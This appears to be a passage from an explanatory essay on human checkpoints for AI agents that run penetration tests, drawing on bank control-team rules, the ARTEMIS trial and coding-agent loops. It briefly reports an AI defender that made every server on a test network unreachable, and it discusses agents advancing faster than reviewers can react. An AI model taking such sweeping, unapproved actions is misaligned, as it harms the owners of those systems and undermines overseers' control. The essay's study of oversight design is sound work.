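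Macedo examined 50 loops from a public catalogue. A loop is a reusable set of instructions that lets a coding agent keep working until a check shows that it has finished. Of these loops, 36% included human approval, mostly before destructive or financial actions, or actions that affected live or outside systems. Only one loop used a person as its main check. Macedo classified the loops alone, and the catalogue is not a random sample. The 36% figure describes what designers wrote into the instructions, so it does not show how often or how well people actually reviewed the agents' work.

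### Supervision on live networks

European banks already have people whose job is to supervise attacks on live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which human testers imitate the methods of real attackers who might target the firm. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework sets out how to run these tests.

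Under both sets of rules, a control team inside the firm manages the test. The firm's defenders do not know about the test, so their reactions remain realistic. The control team reviews the testers' attack plan, follows their progress and can suspend the test if it threatens the business. It can also give testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, if they cannot get further on their own.

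This is a good model for choosing the person at a checkpoint. The control team knows which systems the business depends on and can contact their owners, which an outside tester often cannot do. The leg-up would also be useful for AI agents: if an agent keeps failing to obtain an administrator's credential, the reviewer could give it a test account with the same rights so that it can continue to the next stage. The client would still learn what an attacker could do from there, but the report would have to say that the agent had been helped.

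The pace would have to change, however. The attack phase of these tests lasts at least 12 weeks, which gives a control team time to ask questions and call people. An AI agent may go through several stages in an hour. Unless the harness forces the agent to halt between stages, the control team would mostly learn about each stage after it was over.

The Stanford-led trial of ARTEMIS, software that lets language models carry out penetration tests, shows one way to supervise an AI agent on a live network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ARTEMIS against human professionals on a university's network. The IT staff knew about the test. When a flagged action was one they would normally have stopped, they reviewed it by hand and let it proceed.

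This halt was triggered by risk, but by the defenders' side rather than the harness, so the reviewers could see what was happening on the network without relying on the agent's own reports. But they saw only flagged activity, and a quiet login with a valid password might never be flagged. Their approvals also served mainly to keep the test going. The trial shows that an owner can let an agent work on a live network with staff standing by, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes their supervision prevented.

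The paper lists as a limitation that the staff knew about the test, which made the defence less realistic. A control team would partly solve this, since only a few people would know and the other defenders could react normally. But someone would then have to make sure the defenders did not go as far as rebuilding servers overnight in response to a test.

The trial was also short. Participants had up to 10 hours of active work and four days of access to the systems, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. Three 15-minute checkpoints would take up 7.5% of a 10-hour test but less than 1% of the 80 working hours in a two-week test.

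### Whether checkpoints are too slow

Pausing a test for the client's permission may give the client a false sense of security, because real attackers don't have to wait. Three 15-minute halts would almost double the length of even the slowest successful attack on the MHBench test networks, which took 54 minutes. Each halt also gives the client's defenders more time to notice the attack, so the test may not show whether they could stop one at full speed.

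The available evidence on speed comes from coding. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted Claude Code's auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes. These users were not randomly assigned to auto mode, and the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch. Completing more changes also doesn't necessarily mean the code was better. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

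Some attackers accept the delay that human checkpoints cause. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, kept a few decisions for themselves. Once the PaperCut attacker had more footholds than he could use, breaking in faster gained him little. An attacker who also let his agents decide what to do with each foothold would not have had this problem.

A tester can recover some of the lost speed and still keep the most important halts. The client can confirm who owns a group of hosts before the test starts and approve several stages on those hosts together. The agent can then move among them at full speed and halt only when it is about to leave the group or do something irreversible. This would suit a test of how quickly defenders react, but it would not help with a route through a supplier that has refused to take part.

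The case for skipping approvals is stronger for defenders. If an attacker can take over a Windows network in five minutes, a defending agent can't wait 15 minutes for permission to disconnect an infected laptop. The firm owns the laptop and can reconnect it later, so it can authorise this kind of action in advance and review it afterwards. The authorisation still needs limits. On one test network, an AI defender made every server unreachable, and a firm would probably want a person to decide before an agent does that.

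Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than delay. One reviewer could cover about ten tests in an eight-hour day if no two agents halt at the same time. That would mean 30 checkpoints a day, most of them probably uneventful, and reviewers might start to approve them as automatically as programmers approve commands. To test this, one could plant an occasional bad request, as in Anthropic's experiment, and count how many the reviewers catch.
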